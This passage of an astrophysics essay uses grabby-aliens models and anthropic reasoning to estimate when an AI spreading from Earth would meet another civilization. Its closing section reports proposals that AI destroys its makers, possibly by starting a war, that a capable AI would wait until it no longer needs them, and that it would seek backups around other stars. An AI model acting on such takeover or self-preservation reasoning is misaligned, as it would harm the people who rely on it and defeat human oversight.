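A higher power makes meetings happen earlier because civilizations originate closer together in time. More of them begin before any has expanded very far, so each has closer neighbours and ends up with less territory.

These times are too short for humanity because they cover all grabby civilizations, including those that can already see others when they begin. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, about 83% of them can. Humans see no others, so our nearest neighbour is probably further away or started later than usual. Hanson and colleagues account for this when they choose which origins can represent today to convert model time to years, but they report meeting times for every civilization.

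Solving the same model only for civilizations that begin today under an empty sky gives approximately these results:

| Power and speed | Average share of the universe taken today | Time until meeting, 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, half of light speed | 10% | 0.85 billion years | 2.3 billion | 3.2 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 12, three quarters of light speed | 28% | 0.2 billion years | 0.6 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.4 billion |
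| 6, almost light speed | 45% | 0.01 billion years | 0.3 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.7 billion |

The range of 200 million to 2 billion years is therefore a good summary if grabby civilizations expand at close to the speed of light. If they expand at half the speed of light, the model gives a wait of roughly 2 to 5 billion years.

The difference is greatest for the earliest meetings. In the published results for expansion at half the speed of light, 1% of civilizations meet another within 19 million years. A civilization that sees an empty sky has almost no chance of meeting another that soon, because it would already see a neighbour that close. Only a neighbour expanding at almost the speed of light could be so near and not yet be visible.

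The share of the universe already taken also depends on speed. If an empty sky were no evidence either way, the filling equation would give an average of

1 − 2^(−*n*/(*n*+1))

This is 41% for a power of 3, 45% for a power of 6 and 47% for a power of 12, which matches the published estimate of 40% to 50%. But an empty sky leaves the estimate unchanged only if frontiers move at almost the speed of light. If they are slower, an empty sky implies that humanity is early and that less of the universe is full. At half the speed of light, the typical civilization that sees an empty sky is among the first tenth to begin.

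### How common quiet civilizations would have to be

The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be, given the chance that one becomes grabby. Hanson and colleagues suppose that *R* civilizations reach roughly the human level for every one that becomes grabby, so a civilization like humanity's has a 1/*R* chance of becoming grabby.

They estimate how large *R* must be to expect even one other human-level civilization in various places. The figures below are for a power of 6 and expansion at almost the speed of light. For cases where the civilization must still be active, they assume it lasts a million years.

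| Where the other civilization would be | *R* needed to expect one |
|---|---|
| Active at a place and time that telescopes on Earth could see now | More than 1,000 |
| In the Milky Way at any time so far | More than 10,000 |
| Active in the Milky Way now | More than 10 million |

A rough calculation supports the figure of 10,000. A grabby civilization might end up with about 10 million average galaxies. The Milky Way has as many stars as 1,000 average galaxies, so this territory would equal about 10,000 Milky Ways, and about one in 10,000 galaxies of that size would produce a grabby civilization. To expect one human-level civilization in the Milky Way, there must then be about 10,000 human-level civilizations for each one that becomes grabby.

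If grabby civilizations expand more slowly, more of them are needed to fill the universe by the same date, so the required ratio *R* is lower. Rational Animations calculates that at a third of the speed of light, an *R* of roughly 400 would be enough to expect that another civilization once existed in the Milky Way. If quiet civilizations last 100,000 years instead of a million, the ratio needed to find one active now is ten times as high.

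If humanity has a good chance of spreading through space, we therefore probably won't find other civilizations in the Milky Way. When one of the paper's authors asked Twitter users about humanity's chances, the median answer implied an *R* of about 2.5. With a ratio that low, there has almost certainly never been another civilization in the Galaxy. If astronomers did find one nearby, it would suggest that civilizations rarely expand and that an AI from Earth probably won't either.

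According to *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping and Loeb both misread the figure of 10,000 as meaning that humanity has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. Hanson points out that the grabby-aliens paper doesn't estimate that chance. If the Milky Way has never had another civilization, *R* could be at most about 10,000, and humanity's chance could be much better than one in 10,000.

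Kipping's own explanation needs a far higher ratio. He suggests that red dwarf planets are barren, that intelligence may be almost inevitable on planets like Earth, and that civilizations hardly ever expand. Hanson replies that the observable universe would then contain an enormous number of civilizations, almost none of which had expanded. He finds this hard to believe, because interstellar travel looks feasible and the pressures to expand seem obvious. He finds it easier to believe that life usually gets stuck early in its history.

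### How the simplifications affect the dates

In the model, every grabby civilization expands at the same speed. Hanson and colleagues argue that competition favours faster expansion and that differences between local groups average out over large distances. A common speed is plausible for civilizations that have had millions of years to perfect their engineering, but an AI might leave Earth with a slower design.

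In the worked example, the two frontiers meet after 840 million years, when the civilization from Earth has covered a third of the distance between the two homes. If its AI expanded at half the rival's speed, the meeting would come later, after about 1.1 billion years, but the AI would have covered only 22% of the distance.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the chance of an origin keeps rising as a power of time, because new stars will become rarer and some planets will stop being habitable. Hanson and colleagues compared the power law with their more detailed model of stars and planets. If humanity is near the middle of the list of origin dates, the two usually agree to within a factor of two, provided that life needs at least three hard steps and planets can stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. If humanity is one of the first, the power law is much less accurate, unless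 life needs at least ten hard steps, or needs several and planets can stay habitable for a long time.

This matters most if civilizations expand slowly, because an empty sky then implies that humanity is early. In the published scenario for expansion at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of grabby civilizations begin after today. If new ones become rarer as star formation declines, there will be fewer rivals than the power law implies, and the first meeting will come later than 2 to 5 billion years from now. The dates for expansion at close to light speed are more reliable, because humanity is then more likely to be near the middle in order of appearance.

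The simplified history of cosmic expansion is a smaller problem for early meetings. Hanson and colleagues note that a single power law best fits the actual growth of the universe with a power of about 0.9, but they use two thirds because 0.9 gives more extreme results.

A power of two thirds also works better than 0.9 for model time. It implies that 41 billion years of model time have passed since the Big Bang, close to the 46 billion that follows from Ord's figures, whereas 0.9 implies 138 billion. The threefold correction to *n* that Hanson and colleagues suggest comes from the power of 0.9, so it is probably much too large. If life on Earth needed only two or three hard steps, this weakens the case for an *n* as high as 6, and a lower *n* would mean later meetings.

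The simplification fails for the distant future. In a universe that grew as the two-thirds power of its age, model time would increase without limit and every expanding civilization would eventually meet another. In the real universe, any meeting the model dates to more than about 20 billion years from now would probably never happen. Rational Animations reads meeting times of up to 50 billion years off the paper's graphs, so the latest of those meetings would probably not occur.

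### Whether humanity is a typical starting point

Under the random-rank assumption, today is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin, although humanity has not begun to expand and might never do so. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby and that, if it does, it will do so within about 10 million years. They see no reason to think that humanity's place and time are unusual among those where grabby civilizations begin.

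They use an analogy to defend relying on an event that may never happen. Someone on a strange planet notices how things fall and bounce, and judges that they could jump 1.3 metres high there, compared with half a metre on Earth. They can conclude that gravity is weaker there, even if they never jump. Similarly, the date when humanity could become grabby might be informative even if humanity never does.

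The analogy shows that a hypothetical event can provide evidence, but not that humanity's date is typical. How high someone could jump depends directly on gravity, whereas the date when humanity could expand depends on *k* only if we assume that humanity is a random draw from the list of origins. A reader of *How Far To Grabby Aliens?* similarly objected that many other probability distributions fit what humans know about their position, and that Hanson's estimates need this particular one.

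The dates in years depend entirely on the assumption about humanity's rank among grabby civilizations. The next meeting is further away if humanity is unusually early and closer if it is unusually late. Without any such assumption, the simulation would still show how origins are spaced relative to one another, but not whether the first meeting was a hundred million or a hundred billion years away.

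It is also unclear why humans should compare themselves only with civilizations that have not yet expanded. Aaronson points out that there could be trillions of times as many conscious experiences inside expanding civilizations as outside them. He says Hanson accepts without explanation that our experiences are of the earlier, human kind, and starts from there to explain the other observations.

Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that this undermines the model. If humans should be surprised not to live around a red dwarf because most observers would, they should also be surprised not to belong to a grabby civilization. Excluding grabby observers from the comparison because humans know they are not among them would avoid the problem, but the same reasoning would exclude observers around red dwarfs and remove the puzzle the model was meant to solve.

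Barta considers another solution, in which grabby civilizations expand but contain few or no observers. They might be robotic engineering projects, for example, or beings that behave intelligently without being conscious. Humans would then be typical observers even if such civilizations were about to fill the universe. An AI without conscious experience could be such a civilization, and the model would give the same meeting dates for it as for any other.

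## How reasoning about our own existence changes the estimates

The grabby-aliens dates for first contact are based on the assumption that humanity is a random draw from the civilizations that have yet to expand. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason from our own existence. The main alternatives give very different odds that other expanding civilizations exist.

### Two rules and a small example

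Suppose two universes seemed equally likely at the start. The sparse one produces 10 civilizations at the human stage, and all of them see an empty sky. The crowded one produces 1,000, of which 900 can see an expanding civilization and 100 see an empty sky, as humans do.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) weights each universe by the share of its civilizations that see an empty sky. That share is 100% in the sparse universe and 10% in the crowded one, so SSA favours the sparse universe by ten to one. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead uses the number of civilizations that see an empty sky, which is ten in the sparse universe and 100 in the crowded one, so it favours the crowded universe by ten to one.

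The odds under SSA also depend on the reference class, the set of observers from which we assume humans are randomly drawn. If the class includes only civilizations that see an empty sky, the share that sees one is 100% in both universes, so the odds stay even. Under SIA, the odds are ten to one with either class.

Kipping argues that under SSA, the fact that humans live in an untouched region provides little evidence on its own about how full the universe is. If the reference class contains only observers in such regions, that fact is equally certain however full the universe is.

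SSA gives more informative estimates when it accounts for how late humanity arrived, as Olson's estimates do. But *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* points out two drawbacks of that method. It requires a forecast of how often civilizations will arise in the far future, which depends heavily on whether red dwarfs have inhabited planets. It also implies that a more hostile early universe can make expanding civilizations more common. A hostile start would put humanity closer to the first possible civilization, so the period in which civilizations can arise must also end sooner for humanity to be typical.

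### The universe that SIA favours

SIA pulls in two directions. A higher rate of origins produces more civilizations like humanity's, but it also fills the space where they could arise. Kipping assumes that observers like humans appear in proportion to λ, the rate at which expanding civilizations arise. He multiplies this by the share of the universe that is still empty, which gives a weight of

λ × e^(−*k*λ)

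Here *k* combines the expansion speed, the density of galaxies and the time available, so *k*λ is the *X* of the filling equation. Up to a constant factor, the weight is about 0.010 when *k*λ is 0.01, 0.37 when it is 1, and 0.034 when it is 5. The weight is highest when *k*λ is 1, and the universe is then about 63% full.

The peak is broad. If every order of magnitude of the rate λ was equally likely beforehand, SIA makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely, with an average of 50%. But if λ could originally have fallen anywhere in 100 orders of magnitude, SIA raises the chance that the universe is between 10% and 90% full from about 1% to 80%.

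Kipping's calculation takes the present date as given. He also considers a version of SIA that counts moments of experience instead of observers, so how long a universe produces them matters. While matter dominates a universe's expansion, a fourfold increase in λ halves the time until the universe is half full, but the total number of moments still doubles. This version therefore favours higher rates and universes that fill up quickly. Kipping doesn't treat this as a full calculation, because it leaves out the lifetimes of stars and civilizations.

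He also argues that SIA lends some support to the existence of expanding civilizations. If nothing limited the number of observers, SIA would favour a universe crowded with civilizations, but astronomers have found none. Something must therefore limit the number, and expansion would do so very effectively. Kipping acknowledges that there are other possible explanations. The argument also assumes that astronomers would have noticed a crowded universe, but they might easily have missed one full of quiet civilizations.

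### What SIA implies for rivals and meetings

Olson applies SIA to the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, assigning equal prior probability to each order of magnitude. The result does not depend on the history of planet formation, or on the exact range of rates if that range is wide enough. For civilizations that expand at a fraction *v* of light speed, the expected number visible from Earth is 1/*v*³ − 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *v*³.

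Olson then works out what it would mean if a complete search of the sky found nothing. The last two columns of this table assume that result, and the figures for today follow from Olson's formulas.

| Expansion speed | Expected number visible before a search | Chance of at least one | Average share filled today, after an empty search | Average share eventually filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 14% |
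| 50% | 7 | 88% | 11% | 95% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 49% | 34% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 3% | 49% | 99% |

Even if we saw no sign of other civilizations, they would probably still take almost everything, unless they expand slowly. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they almost certainly exist somewhere.

Olson gives no meeting time, but it can be roughly estimated from the same formulas. If the sky is truly empty, an AI leaves Earth now, and origins roughly follow Olson's history, the median wait for a meeting is about 3.5 billion years at half the speed of light and 0.7 billion years at almost the speed of light. Under the same conditions, the grabby-aliens model with a power of 6 gives 3.2 billion and 0.8 billion years.

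The two methods agree because both place today in the middle of the period when expanding civilizations appear. The SIA method does this by counting observers, while Hanson and colleagues assume that the universe will fill up and that humanity's rank is random.

Lukas Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimates how much would be left for Earth. The calculation starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption about life, with a median of one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finnveden then calculates that civilizations from about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have reached the Milky Way by now. If each planet has a chance *f* of producing an expanding civilization, the chance that none of them did is

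(1 − *f*)^(1.74 × 10¹⁶)

This practically rules out values of *f* above 10⁻¹⁵. SIA has the opposite effect, making it more likely that life and intelligence are common. Together they give a median *f* of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, with a peak at 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. By the filling equation, the universe is 49% full at the median and 62% full at the peak, which is essentially Kipping's result.

Finnveden next simulates the spread of civilizations at 80% of light speed. The simulation scatters 100,000 points through a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius to represent about 400 billion galaxies. It runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old and records when a civilization first reaches each point. Finnveden compares these dates with the dates when probes leaving Earth now would arrive.

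On average, Earth's civilization gets to 5% of the reachable universe first, and others already hold the other 95%. They would eventually have taken 64% of Earth's share too, so if nobody left Earth, others would end up with about 98%. Different assumptions about the history of planet formation and how long civilizations take to evolve move the 64% figure to between 49% and 81%. The pessimistic assumption about how often life begins hardly matters, since the median *f* would rise only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ if the median were one origin per planet instead of one per 10¹⁰⁰.

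The less likely cases in which rivals are rare raise the average considerably, to 5%. At the median *f*, Earth gets only 0.5%. Finnveden gives no meeting date, but an unobstructed frontier moving at 80% of light speed would cover that 0.5% in about 3 billion years, and it would meet its nearest rival sooner.

### Slower travel and fewer survivors

SIA also affects what humans should expect of their own future. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, consider the chance *q* that a human-stage civilization goes on to expand, and the maximum practical speed *v* of that expansion. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and of each value of *v* by *v*³. This favors low values of both, because rare or slow expansion would leave room for more civilizations like humanity's.

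Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of human-stage civilizations expand or that only one in a hundred does. SIA shifts the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of one in a hundred. This makes every independent cause of failure more likely, including extinction, and Olson and Ord show that no search of the sky can reverse the shift. Starting to expand would reverse it completely. SIA therefore changes the estimated chance that an AI from Earth ever spreads, but not the estimates of what it would meet if it did.

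SIA's near-certainty about meeting rivals applies only to universes where expansion is feasible. Finnveden assumes that at least one civilization in 10,000 expands, partly to set aside universes where expansion is practically impossible. Such universes could hold enormous numbers of human-stage civilizations, and SIA would strongly favour them. An AI that is already spreading between galaxies is in a universe where expansion is feasible, so the forecast applies to it.

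The effect on speed is stronger. Under SIA, someone who starts with equal odds for maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% confident of the slower one. But slow civilizations should be easy to see. A perfect search that found nothing would make the odds equal again. By Olson and Ord's formula, finding nothing in a search able to detect only a tenth of the visible civilizations would still lower the 99.9% to 88%. They leave open how many of these civilizations existing surveys should have noticed.

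Olson and Ord treat the prediction about speed as a test of SIA. They predicted that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star at 20% of light speed, would run into unforeseen difficulties. If much faster travel begins to look practical, that would count against SIA and the pessimism about survival that follows from it.

### Why SSA can leave humanity alone

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) applies both rules to the same model. The model has eight uncertain inputs: the number of hard steps, their difficulty, how long the easier steps take, the chance of passing any one-time hurdles, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, how habitable the early universe was, the share of civilizations that become grabby, and how fast grabby civilizations expand.

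For each combination, Cook calculates how many civilizations would arise today on a planet like Earth and see no grabby civilization. SIA uses that number, while SSA divides it by the number of observers in the reference class. Cook repeats the calculation for three sets of starting assumptions that differ in how many hard steps life is likely to need. In the middle set, the median is about one human-stage civilization in a volume the size of the observable universe.

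| Chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe | Few hard steps | Middle | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting everyone | 68% | 89% | 95% |

In his model, the choice between the two rules matters far more than the choice between these two reference classes. Under SSA with the middle assumptions, there is about an 85% chance that no other grabby civilization ever enters the region Earth could reach, in which case an AI from Earth would never meet one.

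The same world nonetheless fits the evidence best under both SIA and SSA with the smaller class. In this world, chosen from a million random combinations, life needs five hard steps, and grabby civilizations travel at 80% of light speed and already hold about 22% of the universe. A civilization from Earth would end up with about 0.1% of the region it could affect, and others would hold nearly all of the rest. The median wait before people on Earth could see a grabby civilization is about 1.5 billion years. An AI that left now would probably meet one slightly sooner, because the two frontiers would be approaching each other.

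SSA still favours an empty universe because the starting assumptions include so many ways for it to be empty. If planets don't stay habitable for long, humanity's arrival date is fairly typical, so worlds where humanity is alone fit the evidence nearly as well as worlds where it isn't. SIA gives those worlds where humanity is alone almost no weight because they contain so few civilizations.

This contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in Cook's view use SSA without saying so. He also objects that they switch reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but judge humanity's earliness against civilizations on every kind of planet. If they used the wider class throughout, humanity's early date would be evidence for few hard steps or short-lived planets, and much of the puzzle would disappear.

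In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson agrees that few steps or short-lived planets would also explain humanity's early date, but says Cook's starting assumptions favour both. Cook's median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. When Cook raised his median to 500 billion years, SSA still gave a 58% chance that humanity is alone.

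Hanson is right that a deadline set by grabby civilizations remains a possible explanation, but 58% is too high for humanity's date alone to show that such a deadline exists. The answer depends on how long planets stay habitable, which astronomers may be able to find out. Cook concludes that if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, SSA also makes other grabby civilizations likely.

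### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a different kind of all-or-nothing conclusion. They start with a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. The chemical will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because it would dissolve in about half only if the conditions in the room were right at the threshold for dissolving it.

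They apply the same idea to technological life. Imagine a fixed number of places that it could occupy. It appears in empty places at one rate and dies out in occupied ones at another. When the two processes balance, the occupied share is

*F* = *R* / (1 + *R*)

where *R* is the birth rate divided by the death rate. *F* is 10% when *R* is one ninth and 90% when *R* is 9, so the whole transition takes less than two orders of magnitude. If *R* could equally well lie anywhere in a range of 40 orders of magnitude, there is only about a 5% chance that *F* is between 10% and 90%.

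Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full universe because there is no good evidence of anyone else, and because Earth had no technological life for almost all of its history. The universe is then nearly empty unless *R* happens to fall in the narrow transition, as optimists about finding aliens must hope.

Kipping explains in his later paper that this argument is weaker if civilizations expand. Kipping and Lewis treat a full universe as full of observers, but in the expansion model it has almost no room for observers like humans, who could exist only in the gaps. Those observers would see an untouched history like the Earth's whether or not the universe was nearly full, so that history no longer rules out a nearly full universe as easily. The probability of such a universe then depends on the rule for reasoning from one's own existence. SIA favours the middle of the range, which Kipping and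 Lewis consider contrived, because observers like humans are most numerous there.

### How far to trust either rule

Philosophers criticize SIA with the story of the presumptuous philosopher, who keeps betting that observers are plentiful even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Olson sees the same overconfidence in the SIA estimate for expanding civilizations. However wide the original range of rates, SIA narrows it to about three orders of magnitude, using little more than the fact that humanity exists in an empty galaxy at the present date. Olson calls the use of SIA the weakest link in the argument.

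*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that SIA favours universes where life spreads between stars, because a single origin could then seed billions of planets. The Milky Way should then contain many planets with life, even if life rarely begins. That would make it more puzzling that no expanding civilization from any of them has reached the Earth.

SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose a crowded universe contained a million civilizations that saw neighbours for every one that saw an empty sky. Under SSA, our seeing an empty sky would be enough to reject that universe at odds of a million to one. Excluding the civilizations that see neighbours from the reference class would avoid this, but there is no agreed rule for whom to exclude.

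Including simulated observers barely changes Cook's results under either rule. Under SIA the chance of being alone stays at or below 0.2%, and under SSA it stays between 64% and 95%. Cook adds several kinds of simulation, some that copy a civilization's own past and some that copy a representative sample of civilizations. Simulated people could outnumber real ones even if a civilization used only a tiny share of its resources to simulate them. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and Cook cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization controlling the Virgo supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second.

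These calculations still assume that the sky we observe is real. Finnveden notes that a simulation would need less computing power with a fake sky, and that its makers might prefer to keep aliens out. If humans are simulated, the lack of visible aliens may not be evidence about the universe outside the simulation, and the estimated meeting dates would not apply to anything humans could experience.

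### Decisions instead of probabilities

Finnveden and Cook both prefer to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA. They use Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which deals with how to act instead of how likely each universe is. Suppose civilizations arise once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰, with equal odds. In a large enough universe, the first case contains 10¹⁰ times as many copies of any given person, and all of them will make the same choice. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should therefore act as if civilizations were common, while still believing the odds are even.

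The chance of being alone that someone should act on depends on their values. In Cook's model, it is 0.2% for someone who cares about total welfare. For someone who cares about average welfare, it is between 70% and 94%, because one civilization has more influence over the average when there are few others. Expected dealings between civilizations can reverse either result. Someone who cares about average welfare should plan for a crowded universe if the prospects for trade are good enough, and someone who cares about total welfare should plan for an empty one if the risk of war is high enough, since war would waste resources wherever rivals exist.

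These figures measure how much is at stake in each kind of universe. People designing an AI that might one day meet another civilization could use them, but the figures don't make a meeting more likely or sooner.

### What holds under every rule

Contact in the near future is extremely unlikely under every approach. Cook finds a negligible chance that grabby civilizations become visible or arrive within the next thousand years, even under SIA. In the world that best fits the evidence, the chance that light from one arrives in the next century is about one in 20 million. This assumes that none is already visible. Cook thinks it more likely that astronomers have overlooked one than that the first light will arrive so soon.

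Each rule also implies that expanding civilizations did not fill nearly everything billions of years ago, though SSA does so only if we count the date humanity appeared as evidence. If they had, civilizations like humanity's would be very rare today, and most would have appeared much earlier.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) and the random-rank assumption disagree mainly about whether there are any rivals to meet. If there are enough rivals to eventually fill most of the universe, both put the typical first meeting between several hundred million and a few billion years away, depending on how fast civilizations expand. If there are not enough, an AI from Earth could keep expanding until the galaxies ahead of it were out of reach.

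## Explanations of the silence and what each implies for a meeting

The sky could look empty for several reasons, and each leads to a different forecast for an AI that spreads from Earth. If civilizations are extremely rare, the AI may never meet one. If they exist but stay close to home, it could find some within a few million years and still never meet another expanding civilization. If they have already spread without anyone on Earth noticing, it could meet one almost as soon as it left.

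### Civilizations are rare

The silence is puzzling because simple estimates predict plenty of civilizations. Many of these use the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed for a meeting in 1961:

*N* = stars formed per year × share with planets × habitable planets per system × share of those with life × share of those with intelligence × share of those that are detectable × years a civilization stays detectable

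The Drake equation estimates *N*, the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way at any one time, by multiplying several factors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor and ignoring how uncertain it is.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show the problem. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the nine factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies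 raise it, and the median is only about nine.

The same thing happens with real estimates. Published values of *N* run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord randomly combined published guesses for each factor and got a mean of 53 million civilizations, but also a 30% chance of fewer than one in the Milky Way. They count *N* below 1 as alone in the Galaxy and *N* below 10⁻¹⁰ as alone in the observable universe.

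They then put in their own view of what scientists know. The biggest unknown is how often life begins, which depends on how much suitable material a planet has, how long the right conditions last, and how often the right reaction happens in a given volume. The amount of material alone could vary by a factor of 10²⁰. The reaction rate is far more uncertain, because the time a random search takes to find a working molecule grows exponentially with the molecule's size. They therefore centre their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of *N* is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

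The probabilities of being alone rise once they take account of what people have failed to find:

| Evidence | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled this part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

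The last row assumes that a civilization would have spread here and that humans would have noticed. The row above it assumes that galaxy-wide energy use has a 50% chance of being possible and that, if it is, 1% of civilizations achieve it.

The width of the estimate for the origin of life matters more than its centre. Raising the central estimate ten-billion-fold would barely change the results, because so much of the range would still lie far below what is needed to fill a galaxy. But with a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the 38% in the first row would drop to about 10%. No experiment has determined that width. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord consider their figure conservative, but a chemist who expected a reliable route to life would choose a much narrower range.

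Correlated factors could also weaken the argument. For instance, if life can spread between planets, one lucky origin produces many inhabited worlds. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord tested this and found only a modest effect. The self-indication assumption is a bigger challenge. Finnveden found that, under this assumption, a similarly wide and much more pessimistic estimate still leads to a universe with many civilizations.

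If the argument is right, the silence is only weak evidence that something will stop an AI from leaving Earth. The evidence in the table lowers the median estimate for how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers the median lifetime of a civilization by no more than a factor of about two.

If we are alone in the observable universe, an AI from Earth would almost certainly never meet another civilization, because the observable universe extends far beyond the galaxies the AI could reach. Being alone in the Milky Way is much weaker evidence against a meeting. Kipping calculates that one expanding civilization per million galaxies would be enough to half fill the universe by now, even at a tenth of the speed of light. An AI from Earth would then eventually meet one, even though almost every galaxy would have produced no expanding civilization.

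### Civilizations do not spread

Civilizations could also be common but stay where they are, most simply because travel between stars is impractical for everyone. An AI from Earth would then be unable to leave the solar system, so it would never physically meet another civilization. If ships could travel between stars but not between galaxies, the AI could spread through the whole Milky Way but would meet only civilizations that had arisen there.

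Any explanation of this kind has to apply to nearly every civilization. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out that even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the puzzle almost unchanged.

#### Patchy settlement

Geoffrey Landis proposed that settlement might spread through the Galaxy the way water seeps through porous rock. In his model, ships have a limited range, and some colonies never send out more ships. As *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) describes the idea, expansion stops after a finite number of colonies and leaves isolated clusters around the home star.

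The outcome depends on how many new colonies each colony founds on average. If the average is 0.9, settlement stops at about ten inhabited systems, including the home system. If the average stays above one, settlement can keep growing, though it may leave gaps. The proposal therefore explains the silence only if the average stays below one for every civilization in the Galaxy, or if the Earth lies in a gap.

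Simulations suggest that settlement is unlikely to leave large gaps in a galaxy. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) cite simulations by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and co-authors in which technology fills a galaxy even when ships have a short range and launch infrequently. Because this would take only a small part of the galaxy's lifetime, Curtis and colleagues expect nearly every galaxy to be either untouched or fully settled.

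If the Milky Way contains isolated clusters, an AI from Earth traveling at a tenth of light speed could reach all of them within about a million years. These early contacts would be with civilizations that had stopped growing. The AI might still wait billions of years to meet another expanding civilization, or never meet one.

#### Limits to growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the Fermi paradox assumes exponential growth, which human history suggests cannot last. Societies that grow exponentially tend to run out of resources, and some have collapsed. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, are just as intelligent but do not grow that way. Alien civilizations might therefore expand too slowly to have arrived, or might have filled the Galaxy and then collapsed.

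They are right that exponential growth has to end. A civilization whose energy use grew by 1% a year would go from the output of one star to that of 100 billion in about 2,500 years, while light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. But the models of expansion need only a frontier that keeps moving, which a civilization could maintain with steady energy use at each star. The frontier would take more than five billion years to cross the Galaxy only if it averaged less than about six kilometres per second, roughly a third of the speed of Voyager 1.

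Collapse is a better explanation of the silence if it reaches every colony. An AI would then find ruins, or survivors living on a smaller scale and no longer expanding.

#### Short lifetimes

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate how short-lived civilizations would have to be if intelligence were common. They assume that the Milky Way has about a million Earth-like planets, that each produces one technological civilization, and that each planet supports life for five billion years. If a civilization lasts *L* years, the expected number in existence at any moment is

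1,000,000 × *L* / 5,000,000,000

This equals one when *L* is 5,000 years, which they treat as the upper limit. The limit is very sensitive to the number of planets. It falls from 50,000 years to 500 as that number rises from 100,000 to 10 million, the range they consider plausible.

The silence does not require a limit that low. Rahvar and Rouhani acknowledge that several civilizations could exist at the same time without noticing one another, and that the silence becomes hard to explain only if civilizations last much longer than about 100,000 years. A short-lived civilization could also still expand. In their model, neighbouring Earth-like planets are about 300 light-years apart, a trip of roughly 3,000 years at a tenth of light speed. A civilization that lasted 5,000 years could send self-copying machines that far and then die out while the machines carried on. Short lifetimes therefore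 explain the silence only if almost none of the million civilizations launched such machines.

#### AI as the Great Filter

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI is the Great Filter. On this view, civilizations develop powerful AI, and it destroys or destabilizes them before they have established themselves beyond their home planet.

This could explain why few biological civilizations last, but it doesn't by itself explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. An AI capable of defeating its makers could go on to expand, and its expansion should be as visible as any other civilization's. For Garrett's proposal to explain the silence, the AI must also usually die out or never expand.

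*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, describes a threshold at which a civilization's machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch probes away from their home planet with little help from living beings. An AI that brought down its makers before this point, for example by setting off a war, could lose the power stations and chip factories it depended on, and might perish as a result. An AI that waited until it no longer needed its makers would avoid this, and more capable AIs seem more likely to wait.

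It might stay at home if it saw no point in leaving. Ivliev discusses a 2026 article in which Sergey Popov argues that civilizations will hand more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop grand projects that rest on prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that an AI with almost any long-term goal would want backups around other stars. He puts this as a condition for launching them:

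*pV* > *c*

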